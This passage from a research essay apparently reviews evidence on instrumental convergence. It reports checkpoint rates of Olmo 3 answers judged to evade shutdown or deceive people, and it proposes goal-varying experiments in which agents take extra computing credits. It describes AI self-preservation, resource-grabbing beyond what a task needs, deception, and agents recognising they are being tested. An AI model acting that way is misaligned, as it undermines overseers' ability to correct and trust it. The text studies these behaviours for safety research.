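If training selects for resource-gathering or resistance to shutdown, these should become more common as training continues. Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson (2026), in *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR*, looked for this increase across 16 checkpoints of a small version of Olmo 3. They gave each checkpoint the same 76 written scenarios, and an AI judge decided whether each answer showed behavior such as evading shutdown or deceiving people.

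| Stage of training | Answers judged instrumental |
|---|---|
| After learning to imitate good answers | 25.0% |
| After learning which of two answers people prefer | 38.2% |
| Reinforcement learning, step 200 | 46.1% |
| Reinforcement learning, step 800 | 22.4% |
| Final model | 11.8% |

The rate rose from 25.0% to 38.2% before reinforcement learning began, then peaked at 46.1%. The second increase may be chance, because with 76 scenarios the margin of error for the peak runs from about 34% to 58%. The fall after the peak is clearer. In a larger version of the model, the rate also fell, from 35.5% after imitation to 22.4% at the end, although nobody tested the stages in between.

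The reinforcement learning rewarded answers that a program could check, as in mathematics and programming. A plan to avoid shutdown does little to help solve an equation, so the covariance between such plans and reward may have been near or below zero. The result is evidence against the idea that reinforcement learning always selects for instrumental behavior. It is weaker evidence about agents trained on long tasks where extra resources help.

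The scenarios also tested only what the model wrote, so a model could learn to say less about deception without becoming less willing to deceive. The results depended on the judge too, since a second AI judge agreed with it on only 55% of the answers at the peak, compared with 88% at the end.

Comparing checkpoints is still closer to observing an organization over time than to running an experiment, because many things change between two stages of training. A better test would be to train identical copies of one model on tasks where extra permissions help some copies earn reward and make no difference to others. If only the copies that benefited started asking for more permissions elsewhere, selection during training would be the likely cause.

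### One environment, many goals

None of these designs shows instrumental convergence, because each task fixes the goal. The seven tasks in *Instrumental Choices* differ in both their goals and their shortcuts, so one can't tell whether a difference between tasks comes from the goal. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues acknowledge that usefulness for a task doesn't establish convergence across final goals. Järviniemi and his coauthors came closer by varying whether the model had a stated goal, but they didn't compare many goals in the same environment.

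The designs also leave out long projects and give the agents no chance to gain lasting power. Some of the agents may have recognized that they were being tested. Only 11 of the 1,680 transcripts in *Instrumental Choices* clearly mention being tested, but a model can recognize a test without the transcript showing it.

The missing experiment would vary the final goal and keep the rest of the environment the same. Suppose an agent works in a simulated office with 100 computing credits and can take more from a shared pool. The experimenters give it one of 20 goals, such as translating a book, finding a cheaper delivery route or cataloguing moths. They should draw the goals at random from a list written by someone else who had not yet seen the office, because otherwise they could choose goals that credits help with. Each goal also needs a version in which extra credits make no difference.

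The rate at which an agent takes extra credits would need to be reported separately for each goal, because different patterns can produce the same average. An agent that took extra credits in every run for one goal and never for the other 19 would average 5%, and so would an agent that took them in one run out of 20 for every goal. Only the second pattern looks like convergence, and only if the agent stops taking credits when they become useless.

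| Explanation | Credits help with the goal | Credits are useless | What else would change the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Means-seeking | The agent takes more for most goals, and most where they help most | It takes none | It stops once the goal is complete |
| Reward-seeking | It takes more if it expects a better score | It takes more only if the grader rewards this | New beliefs about the grader |
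| Copied human ambition | It takes more for most goals | It still takes more | A different character to play |
| Demand from users | It takes what the instructions seem to invite | It does the same | Clearer instructions |
| A habit selected in training | It takes more in tasks that resemble its training | It often still takes more | A different training history |

If the grader rewards success at the assigned goal, means-seeking and reward-seeking predict the same results in the first two columns. To tell them apart, the experimenters would have to put the grader and the goal in conflict, as Højmark and his coauthors did with the grader and OpenAI's leaders.

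The experiment would be inexpensive. If an agent takes extra credits 5% of the time, the chance of never seeing it do so is about 8% in 50 runs and less than 1% in 100 runs. Testing twenty goals, with two versions of each and 100 runs per version, would take 4,000 runs. Wiedermann-Möller and his coauthors estimate that repeating their 1,680 runs would cost about $300. At the same price per run, 4,000 runs would cost about $700 for one model.

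A harder problem is that a goal in a prompt may not be a final goal. An agent whose only final goal is to follow instructions would translate the book or catalogue the moths for the same reason, so its 20 assignments would test a single final goal. To vary final goals, researchers would have to train them into separate copies of a model, much as Højmark and his coauthors trained copies to please different parties. The training would have to exclude examples of gathering resources, since the copies might otherwise repeat what they had seen. Researchers would also need to check that each copy pursues its goal without any prompt.

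If most of the copies then took extra credits only where they helped, and stopped when they had finished, that would be direct evidence that agents with different goals pursue the same means. If only the copies with two or three of the goals did so, the thesis would look much weaker for agents of this kind. Researchers should train several copies with each goal, because copies with the same goal might pick up different habits. With only one copy per goal, researchers could mistake a habit for an effect of the goal.
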